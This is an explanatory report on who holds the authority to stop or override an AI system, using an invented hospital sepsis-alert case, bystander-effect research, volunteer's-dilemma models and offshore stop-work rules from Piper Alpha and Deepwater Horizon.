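# Who Holds the Authority to Stop or Override an AI System, and Why a Power Given to Everyone Often Goes Unused

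## What override authority is and what it takes to hold it

Override authority is the recognised right to overrule the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or to stop the system, even when others object. Organisations that let AI systems sort patients, score loan applications or write and run code face the question of who holds this right, because such systems make errors and somebody must be able to intervene. The EU AI Act requires a "stop" button or something like it for high-risk systems, and public debate tends to focus on the switch. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) argues that stopping a system is an institutional practice and that the switch is only a device. Somebody needs the right to press it and some evidence for doing so. Organisations often give this right to everyone who works near the system.

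In an invented example, a hospital has bought an AI alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters a great deal. The software reads each patient's vital signs and blood results, computes a risk score and pages the ward when the score crosses a threshold. The company that built the alert is its developer, and the hospital, which uses it in its own work, is the deployer. Hospital policy allows any of 20 staff (eight doctors, eight senior nurses, two pharmacists and two IT analysts) to suspend the alert if it "misbehaves". The policy doesn't define that word, and nobody in particular has the job of watching for misbehavior.

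One Saturday night the laboratory updates its software, and results for lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood of very sick patients) start to arrive in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre. This makes the number about nine times larger for the same blood, so the sepsis alert scores ordinary patients as critically ill and pages the wards until morning. Staff who believe the pages give antibiotics to people who do not need them, while those who have stopped believing them may miss a patient who is septic. Suspending the alert is also risky, because no patient gets an early warning while it is off.

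### Overriding, stopping and restarting

An output override is a decision to reject one output of a system while the system keeps running, as when a doctor reads an alert from the system, examines the patient and decides against treatment. A system stop pauses, restricts or switches off the system itself. Restart authority is the right to decide that a stopped system may resume.

At the hospital, different people hold these rights. Any doctor can dismiss a page about her own patient, but only the 20 may suspend the alert. The policy has no rule on restarting it, though the medical director would presumably want the developer to confirm that the units are right again. Perez notes that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect the conditions for restarting it. This omission does harm even before a stop, because a nurse who doesn't know who can restart the alert, or how many days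 that might take, has a good reason to leave it running.

Overriding single outputs is a poor substitute for stopping the system, because it leaves the underlying fault in place. A doctor who dismisses six false pages protects six patients, but she may not recognise the fault, because the pattern shows only across wards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework for human oversight, distinguishes real-time oversight, in which people correct or halt single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people watch performance over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. It adds a compliance layer for enforcing regulations and contracts. One of its worked examples is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. Radiologists and emergency clinicians act on its flags, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and clinical safety officers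 monitor drift, the gradual change in a model's performance over time. A radiologist who can correct one report may therefore be unable to see that the tool has deteriorated, because that shows up in the monitoring done by safety officers, who may never meet the patient.

### Authority, ability, responsibility and accountability

To say that somebody is "in charge" of the alert is to run together four things that can come apart.

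| Term | Meaning | Test at the hospital, 2 a.m. on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The right to act | Would the senior doctor on call accept that this nurse may suspend the alert? |
| Ability | The access, knowledge and time to act | Does she have a login, know what a normal night looks like and have ten free minutes? |
| Responsibility | The duty to act | Is it her job tonight to decide, or merely open to her? |
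| Accountability | Answering for the decision afterwards | Who explains to the hospital board why the alert ran until Monday? |

Engineers who design automated vehicles and aircraft have long had to distinguish these terms. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) defines control as having enough influence on a situation to keep it in the state the controlling person prefers. It links control to ability, authority, responsibility and accountability, and borrows two conditions from the philosophy of responsibility. A person must be able to know what is going on (the knowledge condition) and must be free enough from other influences for her own choice to matter (the freedom condition). Any one of the four elements can be missing while the others are present, and the resulting failures look quite different.

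*Cognitive Technologies* (Woods, 1985) describes a hypothetical computer consultant of the kind that AI researchers were then building. The user enters data, the machine returns a diagnosis, and the user accepts or rejects it. The user is responsible for the outcome and can in principle override the machine. Woods doubted that users have this authority in practice, so they may hold responsibility without authority. He foresaw a double bind in which users either reject everything, finding grounds to call the machine unreliable, or never override it because the consequences of overriding wrongly would be too serious for them. He pointed out that people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over authority and responsibility together. Woods reasoned from an imagined system and cited earlier observations of the same bind with simpler decision aids and industrial automation,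 so he explained how the bind could arise but did not estimate how often it does.

Let *p* be the probability that the alert is faulty, *L* the harm from leaving a faulty alert on, and *W* the harm from suspending a sound one. Suspending is the better choice when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently when *p* > *W*/(*W* + *L*). If *L* is four times *W*, the nurse should suspend the alert as soon as she thinks a fault is more than 20% likely. Now suppose that a wrong suspension would also bring her a reprimand, which she counts as an additional harm of 3*W*. Her threshold rises to 4*W*/(4*W* + 4*W*), or 50%. She still has the same right to suspend the alert, but she will now leave it running when she thinks the probability of a fault is between 20% and 50%.

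People who have the authority to override a system but lack the ability to do it well can cause damage. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, operators overrode an automatic safety system and made the accident worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and the readings it did have suggested too much water. The operators shut off the auxiliary pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the reactor core melted. They intervened without hesitation, but they did not know the state of the plant. The hospital's 20 have a milder form of the same weakness. A pharmacist may recognise that the lactate values are absurd but have no login, while an IT analyst has the login but cannot tell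 a flood of false pages from a real outbreak of infection.

When people have the authority and ability to act but no duty to, the likely failure is that no one acts. Perez describes a case at Davis station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly, but no one pressed the marked stop button, which anyone present may use. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. One incident among strangers before dawn is weak evidence about hospital staff, and some riders may not have noticed the button or understood what they saw. But the case shows that people can have the right to act, a working device and an obvious emergency in front of them, and still not act.

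Accountability is the element most likely to land on the wrong person. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After the Three Mile Island accident, newspapers blamed human error by the operators. Yet plant managers, who could have shut the reactor down in time, had chosen not to, even though they had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose repair set off the accident. Elish saw the same danger for the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver faced possible criminal charges for failing to take over from the automated system. Elish does not claim that operators are blameless, and at Three Mile Island their actions plainly mattered. Her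 evidence is a close reading of a few well-known accidents and their press coverage. It shows that blame can shift in this way, but not how often it does.

These failures suggest the ordering responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability. People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to do, and should have authority only to do what they have the means to do well. A hospital violates both parts of this ordering if it makes one nurse answerable for the alert without giving her a login. Gaube and colleagues consider responsibility without the agency to prevent harm the most critical failure of oversight, because it also creates an illusion of control.

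Under this ordering, someone who was helpless at the crucial moment can still be responsible. Flemisch and colleagues use the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to avoid the collision but is still to blame because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. By the same reasoning, if none of the 20 people on duty that Saturday could log in, whoever wrote the policy and the rota is responsible.

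### Four questions about any stop

Those distinctions concern the person, while Perez asks four questions about the stop itself. Technical affordances cover what can be stopped, at what point and with what side effects. Interruption authority covers who may stop what, under what conditions and against whose objection. Epistemic triggers cover what evidence is enough to justify the stop, and epistemic standing covers whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting it.

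The hospital has partly answered one of them by listing who may suspend the alert, but it hasn't settled what happens when a senior doctor objects. Nobody has checked whether the alert can be suspended on one ward alone, or whether suspending the pages also removes the risk score from the patient's chart. If a trigger is a condition fixed in advance on which somebody must stop the system or decide whether to, "misbehaves" doesn't qualify. A usable trigger might be a night when pages run at three times the monthly average. Standing is perhaps the most awkward of the four. A nurse who reports that her patients look well has a different kind of knowledge from the developer's data scientist, and on a Saturday night only the nurse is in the building.

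To find out which element is usually missing, Perez also had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, no stop occurred. Where a stop had been possible but didn't happen, the missing element depended on the kind of system. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, there was usually some practical way to intervene, but no one had clear authority to use it. For vehicles and robots, there was mostly no practical way to intervene. The percentages deserve caution because they rely on language models' judgements about whether anyone could have stopped a system, which concern events that never took place. "Authority" in his coding also includes the powers of courts and regulators, not only those of staff. Even so, the sepsis alert, which produces information for people to act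 on, looks more like the systems for which authority was missing.

### A permission for 20 and a duty for one

The hospital's policy permits all 20 people to act but requires none of them to, so if they all do nothing on Saturday night, they have all complied with it. If one person has a duty to act and doesn't, that is a breach, and it is clear who committed it. Even before anything goes wrong, the duty gives her a reason to learn what a normal night looks like and to complain if her login has expired, and her colleagues know whom to call. In this report, "holder" means a role, filled by an identifiable person at any given time, that has both the override authority and the duty to use it.

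Gaube and colleagues build this into their definition of human oversight. They describe oversight as a deliberate activity that needs designated, trained individuals. They also expect it to be spread across several people and levels, provided each has an explicit task. On their account, the hospital's mistake was less the number of people, 20, than its failure to assign tasks among them.

The policy and the named holder differ in both the number of people and the kind of rule. A hospital could impose a duty on all 20 people, or give one person a permission without a duty. It could also leave the permission with all 20 and add a duty for one of them. Evidence that a named holder does better than a crowd with a permission is not enough to show which difference caused the better result.

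It is also not obvious that 20 people sharing the authority would do worse than a single holder. If each had an independent 10% chance of suspending the faulty alert on a given night, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. That is nearly as good as a single holder who acts nine times in ten. At 2% each, the group's chance drops to about 33%. The case against shared authority therefore requires either that each person becomes much less likely to act when others could too, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, or that all 20 fail to act for the same reason, such as a shared belief that IT must already know.

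The popular saying that authority held by everyone is held by no one is false as a statement about rights, since each of the 20 may suspend the alert. As a statement about behaviour, it predicts that a power given to everyone goes unused however bad things get. A few well-documented cases in which one member of a large group promptly stopped something would refute this. A weaker claim is that people use a shared power less reliably, or later, than someone with a duty to use it would. That claim is harder to test, because it requires comparing similar faults under different arrangements and recording how long it took before somebody acted.

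## Why people who share a power to act wait for one another

When an escalator at Davis station trapped Steven McCluskey in February 2026, none of the passing riders pressed the stop button. About 12 people walked past before somebody called 911, roughly 18 minutes after he fell, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. Staff from the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, came only in response to that call.

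After the surveillance video came out in May, the MBTA used station screens to show riders where the buttons are and tell them to press one and call 911 in an emergency, according to Particle.news' *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death*. At the end of July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. This time somebody pressed the button within about two minutes, as Perez notes, and the woman had a hand injury.

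The campaign may well deserve some credit, but the two incidents differed in other ways. In July, the rider directly ahead of the woman pressed the button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). The February riders passed on a parallel staircase, which may have kept the button out of their view. By July, news of the death had also spread well beyond the station screens. Two incidents are too few to separate these explanations. They also don't show how often riders stop an escalator in time, because a prompt stop rarely makes the news unless someone has recently died at the same place.

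The July incident is evidence against the strongest version of the popular saying, that a power given to everyone goes unused however bad things get. It doesn't show whether the February riders would have done more if each of them had been alone with McCluskey. Answering that requires an experiment that keeps the emergency the same and varies how many people know about it.

### The seizure experiment

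Psychologists took up this question after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, when neighbours supposedly heard her cries and did nothing. That story is doubtful, because Manning and colleagues (2007), cited in Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect*, found it unclear whether any neighbour had heard her and failed to call for help. The experiments that followed don't depend on whether the story is true.

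In the best known of these experiments, described in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had 59 women and 13 men join what the students thought was a discussion of the personal problems of college life in a city. Each student sat in a separate room and spoke over an intercom, but the other voices were recordings. Partway through, one of the recorded speakers seemed to have an epileptic seizure. Some participants believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that one or four more students could hear it too. The experimenters timed how long each participant took to report the emergency.

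Participants who thought others were listening reported more slowly, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. According to the textbook chapter *Bystander Apathy*, 85% of participants who believed they were alone with the victim responded, compared with 31% of those who believed the discussion had six members. Participants' personalities and backgrounds did little to predict who would help.

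The fall from 85% to 31% describes how often one participant responded, but the victim needs only one listener to respond. If five real students had heard the seizure and each had responded independently 31% of the time, the chance of at least one response would have been 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, which is practically the same as the 85% for a single listener. So the experiment is strong evidence that people feel less personal responsibility when others could act, but much weaker evidence that a victim is worse off with five listeners than with one. The calculation assumes that the five decide independently, which people in the same room seldom do. It also ignores the delay, which matters a good deal in a seizure.

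Later studies mostly agree that a person is less likely to help when others are present. Barleben and O'Mahony summarise a 1981 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Latané and Nida, which covered some 6,000 people. In 48 of 56 comparisons, people who were alone helped more often than people in groups. Overall, about 75% of people who were alone helped, compared with under 53% of those in groups. In the meta-analysis *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer and colleagues (2011) also found that bystanders reduce helping, but the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. This may be because danger makes it clearer that something is wrong.

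Philpot and colleagues (2020), in *Would I Be Helped?*, studied security-camera recordings of public conflicts in several countries. Perez cites their main result, that at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten conflicts. The presence of others could still reduce each person's likelihood of helping as much as it did in the seizure experiment, because somebody in a crowd will often step in even when most of the watchers do nothing. The result therefore doesn't refute the bystander effect, although some readers think it does. The footage can't show what each watcher would have done alone, and a street fight is also much easier to recognise as trouble than a faulty sepsis alert.

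### Three reasons to hold back

Latané and Darley broke the decision to help into five steps, which EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* sets out. A bystander must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, decide that they are responsible for acting, work out what to do, and do it. Failure at any step means no help. If a person has an 80% chance of completing each step they reach, they will complete all five only about 33% of the time.

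People often use "the bystander effect" to refer to three causes of inaction that operate at different steps. Diffusion of responsibility operates at the third step. The nurse still suspects that the sepsis alert is faulty and still thinks somebody should suspend it, but she feels less obliged to do it herself because 19 others can.

Pluralistic ignorance acts earlier, while people are still working out what is happening. Each person sees that the others are calm and concludes that nothing is wrong, without realising that they are calm because they are looking at her. Suppose the nurse starts out 40% sure that the alert is faulty. She assumes that a colleague who saw a real fault would speak up half the time, and that a colleague who saw a sound alert would stay quiet. Each silent colleague therefore halves her odds of a fault. Her estimate falls to 25% after one and to about 14% after two.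 In the earlier example she should suspend the alert once a fault is more than 20% likely, so two silent colleagues are enough to stop her from suspending it. If those two are quiet only because they are watching her, their silence carries no information and her estimate should have stayed at 40%.

Fear of embarrassment can also hold the nurse back, even when she is fairly sure of the fault and accepts that the job falls to her. She may dread being seen by the whole ward switching off a safety system that turns out to be working. Like the threat of a reprimand, an audience raises her threshold for acting.

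The seizure experiment is useful partly because it separates the first of these causes from the second. Participants could neither talk to the other supposed listeners nor find out how they were responding, so nobody could have been reassured by seeing others stay calm. Participants' slower responses must have come largely from the mere belief that others could hear. On a busy ward, staff can see one another, and all three causes may operate at once.

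The people who hold back are not indifferent. In an entry for the Perpetrator Studies Network, van Rossum (2019) recounts Darley and Latané's observation that participants who had not reported the seizure seemed, if anything, more emotional than those who had. The psychologists thought these participants felt torn about acting until the moment had passed. Reminding such people to care more would probably do little, because their difficulty is in deciding whether to act.

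Other critics object to the emphasis on numbers. Levine and colleagues (2005), whose work Barleben and O'Mahony describe, had supporters of Manchester United write about their love of the team. On the way to another building, each supporter then saw a jogger fall and appear to be hurt. They were more likely to help him if he wore a Manchester United shirt than if he wore a plain shirt or one from Liverpool, a rival. Supporters who were instead asked to think about being football fans in general helped him as readily in a Liverpool shirt as in a United one, but less often in a plain shirt.

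Levine and Crowther (2008) showed people footage of a man attacking a woman and asked whether they would intervene, varying who the other onlookers were. Women said they would be more likely to intervene among other women and less likely among men, while men were most willing when they were the only man among women. A further study of actual helping showed the same pattern. So adding people can raise or lower a person's willingness to act, depending on who they are to that person.

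Most of the classic experiments used strangers, which seriously limits what anyone can infer from them about organisations. Doctors, nurses and IT analysts in a hospital know one another and share an employer and a purpose. Shared membership may make them more willing to step in for a patient, but also more reluctant to embarrass a colleague who is relying on the alert. Barleben and O'Mahony also report the psychologist Cherry's objection that researchers tend to treat every failure to intervene as a personal failing, when a bystander may have good reasons to hesitate, such as fear for her own safety. Someone who leaves an AI system running because the last person to stop one lost her job has a similar reason.

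### When one person is singled out

If people fail to act because nobody in particular has to, asking one person in particular should help. Moriarty (1975), in *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, tested this with staged thefts in public places. People whom the owner had asked to watch his belongings were far more likely to intervene than people he had not asked. This bears directly on the difference between a permission and a duty, because every bystander was free to challenge the thief and had other people nearby, but only those who were asked had accepted a task. The task was small and definite, however, and the request also gave them a reason to keep looking at the belongings. They may have intervened more often partly because they were paying closer attention, as well as because they felt a stronger sense of duty.

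Being in charge of a group can lead someone to act even without a specific request. In *Who's in Charge Here?*, Baumeister and colleagues (1988) made some participants group leaders and then staged an emergency. The leaders helped more often than the other members of their groups. Their position is closer to that of a senior doctor or a shift manager, who has general charge of a ward but hasn't been told to watch a particular piece of software. But a leader in a brief experiment has little to lose by intervening, whereas a manager who suspends a hospital's alert may have to defend the decision for weeks.

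Competence seems to matter separately from being appointed to act. Cramer and colleagues (1988), in *Subject Competence and Minimization of the Bystander Effect*, compared nurses with people who had no medical training. The presence of a passive bystander made the untrained people less likely to help in an accident, but not the nurses. Nurses know what an injury looks like, so they learn little from another person's calm, and they know what to do next. But they also belong to a profession that expects them to help, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from skill and how much from a sense of duty.

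Together, these experiments support giving one competent person a duty to act in emergencies that last minutes and involve a victim whom people can see or hear. The sepsis alert is a harder case because the harm is spread across wards, the evidence is a rate of false pages, and a nurse's clinical training doesn't cover how the software computes its score. Appointing her would give her the duty, but she might remain at the second step, unsure whether anything is wrong.

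### The volunteer's dilemma

People can also wait for one another without misreading anything or feeling less concern. The sociologist Diekmann (1985) showed this with a game he called the volunteer's dilemma. In the game, *N* people all know that something needs doing, and one person is enough to do it. Everyone gets a benefit *b* if at least one person acts, and nothing otherwise. Anyone who acts loses *c*, which is less than *b*, so that person is still better off than if nobody had acted. The people choose at the same moment and cannot talk.

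A person who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. A person who abstains gets *b* if at least one of the others acts, and nothing otherwise. Since nobody has been singled out, suppose that everyone abstains with the same probability *q*. The chance that all the others abstain is then *q*^(*N*−1), so abstaining is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)) on average. People will be willing to mix between acting and abstaining only if the two are worth the same:

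*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1))

Cancelling *b* leaves *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*, so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)). Everyone abstaining with probability *q* is an equilibrium, meaning that no one can do better by changing her own choice while the others keep to theirs. The probability that all *N* people abstain is then *q*^*N* = (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

Suppose the cost of acting is a fifth of the benefit, so that *c*/*b* = 0.2.

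| People who could act | Chance that any given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 33% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 16% | 16.7% |
| 20 | 8% | 18.4% |

Most of the increase in risk comes from the first few people added. Going from one person to five raises the chance that nobody acts from zero to 13.4%, and the next 15 people add only 5 percentage points. However large the group, this chance stays below *c*/*b*, here 20%. The limit follows from the equation for *q*. Each person must believe that the others will all fail to act with probability exactly *c*/*b*, since otherwise she would have a clear reason to act or not to act. The whole group fails only if she abstains too, so the chance of that is slightly below *c*/*b*.

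So the model's prediction is much milder than the saying that everyone's job is no one's job. If all 20 people at the hospital realised on Saturday night that the alert was faulty, and each privately valued stopping it at five times the trouble, at least one of them would suspend it about 82% of the time. Shared authority does worse as the trouble grows. If a likely reprimand or an argument with a senior colleague made the trouble half as great as the benefit, nobody would act on about 48% of such nights. A person who knew that only she could suspend the alert would still do it, because the benefit would be twice the trouble.

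The seizure experiment allows a rough check on these numbers. Participants who believed that four others were listening responded 31% of the time, which matches the model for five people when *c*/*b* is about 0.23, a plausible ratio for making a phone call or walking down a corridor. But under the model everyone responds when alone, and 15% of the participants who thought they were alone did not. Some people evidently freeze or misread what they hear for reasons that have nothing to do with other people.

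### What naming someone changes

The volunteer's dilemma has other equilibria. If everyone expects the night's senior nurse to suspend the alert, the other 19 have no reason to act. She knows that they won't, so her choice is between *b* − *c* and nothing, and she acts. The same holds for any of the 20, so there are 20 such equilibria. Without an appointment or a custom, the group can't know which one it is in. An appointment can select one, even without a bonus or punishment, by making it common knowledge whom everyone expects to act.

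Naming one person to hold the power also leaves nobody worse off, on average, than sharing it does. When the power is shared, each person's expected payoff is *b* − *c*, the same as a volunteer's, because the risk that nobody acts cancels out the gain from leaving the job to others. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 2, each of the 20 people can expect 8. If one person is named, she still gets 8, and the other 19 get 10 each. She may still feel that this is unfair, particularly if the duty is always hers, which is a reason to rotate it or pay for it.

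Naming one person fails when *c* is greater than *b*. She then does better by doing nothing even when she knows that nobody else will act, so the appointment changes only who gets the blame. This can easily happen when the benefit goes mostly to patients and she bears the cost. An organisation can lower the cost, for instance by promising not to punish an honest mistake and by giving her a working login. It can also attach a penalty *s* to inaction, and she then acts if *c* is less than *b* + *s*. A penalty works only if somebody can tell afterwards that she ought to have acted, which is difficult if she is supposed to act when the alert "misbehaves".

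Once everyone relies on a single named holder, the others stop acting, so nobody suspends the alert if she is asleep or out of reach. With the numbers in the table, 20 people who share the power fail to act on 18.4% of occasions, so a single holder who is unavailable one night in five would do slightly worse. To do better than two people who share the power, who both abstain only 4% of the time, she would have to be available and willing on more than 96% of nights. This assumes that her colleagues don't know she is away. If they do know, the duty can pass to a deputy, or at worst they share the power again. Naming a holder is a clear improvement only when the organisation can keep the role filled.

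### Does failure really grow with the group?

Diekmann's model predicts that each person will act less often in a larger group, and that larger groups will more often end up with nobody acting. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play the game in groups of different sizes. Each person did act less often in larger groups, but outcomes with no volunteer became rarer as groups grew, contrary to the second prediction. This contradicts the claim that adding people to a list makes it less likely that any of them will act.

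Their explanation is that people don't calculate perfectly. Their choices vary somewhat at random, and in a large group a little variation is enough to produce at least one volunteer. Suppose, as a simpler version of this idea, that each person has a 10% chance of being someone who always acts, from conscience or habit, and that everyone else reasons as in the model. With *c*/*b* at 0.2, the chance that nobody acts is the same as in the model for groups of up to 16, because the people who calculate act a little less often, which offsets those who always act. In larger groups the people who calculate all abstain, and the chance that nobody acts is 0.9^*N*, or about 12% for 20 people and 0.5% for 50.

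The hospital could therefore improve its odds by adding people, provided they decide independently and have the means to act. That condition is hard to meet, since all 20 may believe that IT already knows. Unlike those 20 people, players in a laboratory game know the exact rules and payoffs and don't have to wonder whether there is an emergency.

### Waiting and noticing

The volunteer's dilemma gives each person one chance to act, whereas the staff on Saturday night can keep putting it off. Let *h* be the harm that each person feels for every hour that the faulty alert runs, and let *c* again be the cost of suspending it. Someone who knows that she is the only one able to act will do so at once, since by waiting she suffers *h* per hour and pays *c* in the end anyway. With others present she might avoid paying *c* altogether. If each of the *N* people acts at a rate λ per hour, the chance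 that somebody else acts in the next short interval is (*N* − 1)λ times its length. Waiting and acting are equally attractive when the expected saving matches the extra harm:

(*N* − 1)λ*c* = *h*

The group acts at the rate *N*λ, so the average wait before someone acts is 1/(*N*λ), which equals (*N* − 1)*c*/(*Nh*). If suspending the alert is as unpleasant to each person as two hours of false pages, two people wait an hour on average, five wait 1 hour 36 minutes, and 20 wait 1 hour 54 minutes. In this version somebody always acts eventually, but larger groups take longer on average. Most of the delay again comes from the first few extra people.

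All of that assumes everyone already knows about the fault, and larger groups have an advantage in finding out. Suppose any one person would take ten hours on average to spot the problem, the 20 keep watch independently, and whoever spots it first tells the rest immediately. The first of the 20 would then spot it after half an hour on average. With the wait of 1 hour 54 minutes, they would suspend the alert after about 2 hours 24 minutes. A lone holder who had to discover the fault herself would take ten hours on average, even though she would act the moment she saw it. If the 20 watched and reported to a holder who acted at once, she would suspend the alert after about half an hour. This works only if reporting is very little trouble, because otherwise people will wait for one another to report.

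## Stop-work authority in oil, gas and refining

Companies that drill for oil and gas offshore give every worker stop-work authority, the power to halt a job that looks dangerous, but leave the decision to resume to one person. Workers on a Toyota assembly line have a similar power, since any of them may pull a cord to call for help. Suppose a crane on a drilling rig swings a load over two people, and a painter shouts for the crew to stop. The crew must obey at once, even if the painter knows nothing about cranes, and their supervisor makes the load safe. Lifting resumes only when the person with ultimate work authority, who has the final say on safety at the facility, decides that the danger has passed.

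Workers may carry on even when their company has given them the authority to stop. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), which then regulated US offshore drilling, noted in its *Draft Regulatory Impact Analysis for RIN 1010 AD73, Proposed Rule* (2011) that most if not all operators and contractors already gave their workers stop-work authority. It also claimed that someone at the scene could have prevented many past injuries, deaths and spills by stopping work. The reasons nobody did vary a good deal between accidents.

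### Piper Alpha, 1988

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform that Occidental operated in the North Sea. On the evening of 6 July 1988, an explosion in its gas compression module started a series of fires that destroyed it. Only 61 of the 226 people on board survived, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*.

Pipelines connected Piper Alpha to other platforms, including Claymore, which Occidental also ran, and Texaco's Tartan. The crews on both could see Piper Alpha burning but kept pumping oil and gas towards it. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* attributes this to the crews' belief that they could not shut down production without instructions from shore.

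British law already required every offshore installation to have a manager in charge, so Claymore and Tartan each had one person whom everybody could identify. The managers seem to have lacked confidence that the decision to stop production was theirs, which is a different problem from each person in a large group leaving the job to somebody else. Giving more people on Claymore the right to stop production would have done little to help a manager who thought the right belonged to an office onshore.

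The managers also had poor information. The first explosions cut communications between the platforms, which delayed the shutdowns, according to an unsigned post on the engineering blog moonmetrix. By the same account, a faster shutdown would almost certainly not have averted the disaster, because the other platforms could not have burned off enough of the gas in the pipelines in time, but shutting the oil lines would probably have made a difference. An anonymous blog is weak evidence by itself, but the timing fits its point about the gas. The line from Tartan burst about 20 minutes after the first explosion, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, leaving very little time to empty a high-pressure pipeline. The line to Claymore held for about 80 minutes.

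A rule set in advance could have spared the managers much of this difficulty. If the operators had agreed that a platform must stop pumping whenever a connected platform was on fire or out of contact, nobody on Claymore would have needed to contact the shore or work out where the oil was going.

Production pressure had affected an earlier decision too. Rae, who worked on Piper Alpha, told a National Academies workshop that the platform normally shut down for three to six weeks in summer so that workers could remove, test and recertify its safety valves. In 1988, he said, demand for oil and the cash it brought in were too high for Occidental to consider a shutdown, and the company tried to do the work with the platform running. This is one worker's account of a decision made above him. If it is right, people who undoubtedly had the authority to shut down the platform made the important decision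 to keep it running well before the night of the fire.

Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, identified failures of communication and weak management control as the underlying causes. According to the government's statement to Parliament in Hansard (1990), he also concluded that far fewer people in the accommodation block might have died if someone had given them instructions. Smoke killed 109 people that night. Piper Alpha also had a manager in charge, so naming someone to hold authority does not guarantee that they will act, particularly in smoke and confusion with the control room out of use.

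### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

The Deepwater Horizon was Transocean's floating rig, which was drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped up the well and exploded, killing 11 workers. The rig had an emergency disconnect, a system designed to seal the well and detach the rig so that the well would stop feeding a fire on board.

Two people could claim to be in charge of the rig. The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation* (2011) found that the offshore installation manager commanded while the rig was attached to a well, and that the master, the ship's captain, commanded when it was under way or in an emergency. A clerical error in the rig's classification had allowed this split. When the explosions began, the master should have taken charge, but no one clearly handed over command, and he asked the installation manager for permission to disconnect from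 the well. The attempt to disconnect then failed.

The master shared command with only one other person. Unlike a bystander who hopes somebody else will step forward, he was ready to act, but he thought he needed another man's approval. A rule that gives one person the final say, and ensures everyone knows who that is, addresses this problem directly. It might not have saved any lives on the Deepwater Horizon, because the explosions had already happened and the equipment did not work.

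The better opportunity to stop had come a few hours earlier. The crew lowered the pressure inside the well to test whether oil and gas would push in. Pressure built up in the drill pipe, which meant the cement had not sealed the well. *Deep Water* (2011), the National Commission's report on the oil spill, recounts that the drilling crew and BP's representatives discussed the reading and accepted a harmless explanation for it. They then went on replacing the heavy drilling mud with seawater, which removed the weight holding the oil and gas down.

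Any of them could have used stop-work authority, but none did. People who think a test has gone well have no reason to stop work. A single holder of the authority who believed the same explanation would also have thought the well was safe. Pluralistic ignorance may have contributed, if some of them had doubts but took their colleagues' acceptance as reassurance.

Fear may have kept some of the crew quiet on other occasions. The Commission cites a survey of the crew from the month before the blowout, in which 46% felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Respondents were describing their colleagues, so the share who were afraid themselves could be higher or lower. Even so, the figure is striking for a rig whose safety management the same reviewers considered relatively strong.

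### The US offshore rule of 2013

After the Deepwater Horizon accident, US regulators made both kinds of authority compulsory. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) published the final rule in the Federal Register (2013), with its replies to comments on the draft. Companies had until June 2014 to comply with the clauses on stopping work. The current text is in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, where section 250.1930 covers stop-work authority and section 250.1931 ultimate work authority.

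Section 250.1930 requires a company to give all personnel, including contractors, "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work or refuse a task when there is an imminent risk or danger. Imminent risk or danger means anything that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm.

The word "responsibility" makes this a duty on everyone, which is one of the options open to the hospital with its 20 staff. The duty is hard to enforce against any one worker because the regulator's penalties fall on the company, and if ten people watch a dangerous lift in silence, each can blame the other nine. The word "imminent" narrows the duty. The duty clearly covers a load swinging over someone's head, but a pipe that corrodes over ten years may not qualify until it leaks.

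Several commenters pointed out that most offshore work involves some danger, and asked BSEE for an even narrower rule that limited the authority to danger that was both imminent and significant. BSEE refused because significance is difficult to quantify, and left companies to decide which activities and risks their procedures should cover.

The next clause separates calling a stop from carrying it out. Anyone told to stop must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure the work stops in an orderly and safe way. The painter therefore doesn't need to know how to lower the load. He also doesn't have to persuade the crane operator first, which he would probably fail to do because the operator knows more about cranes.

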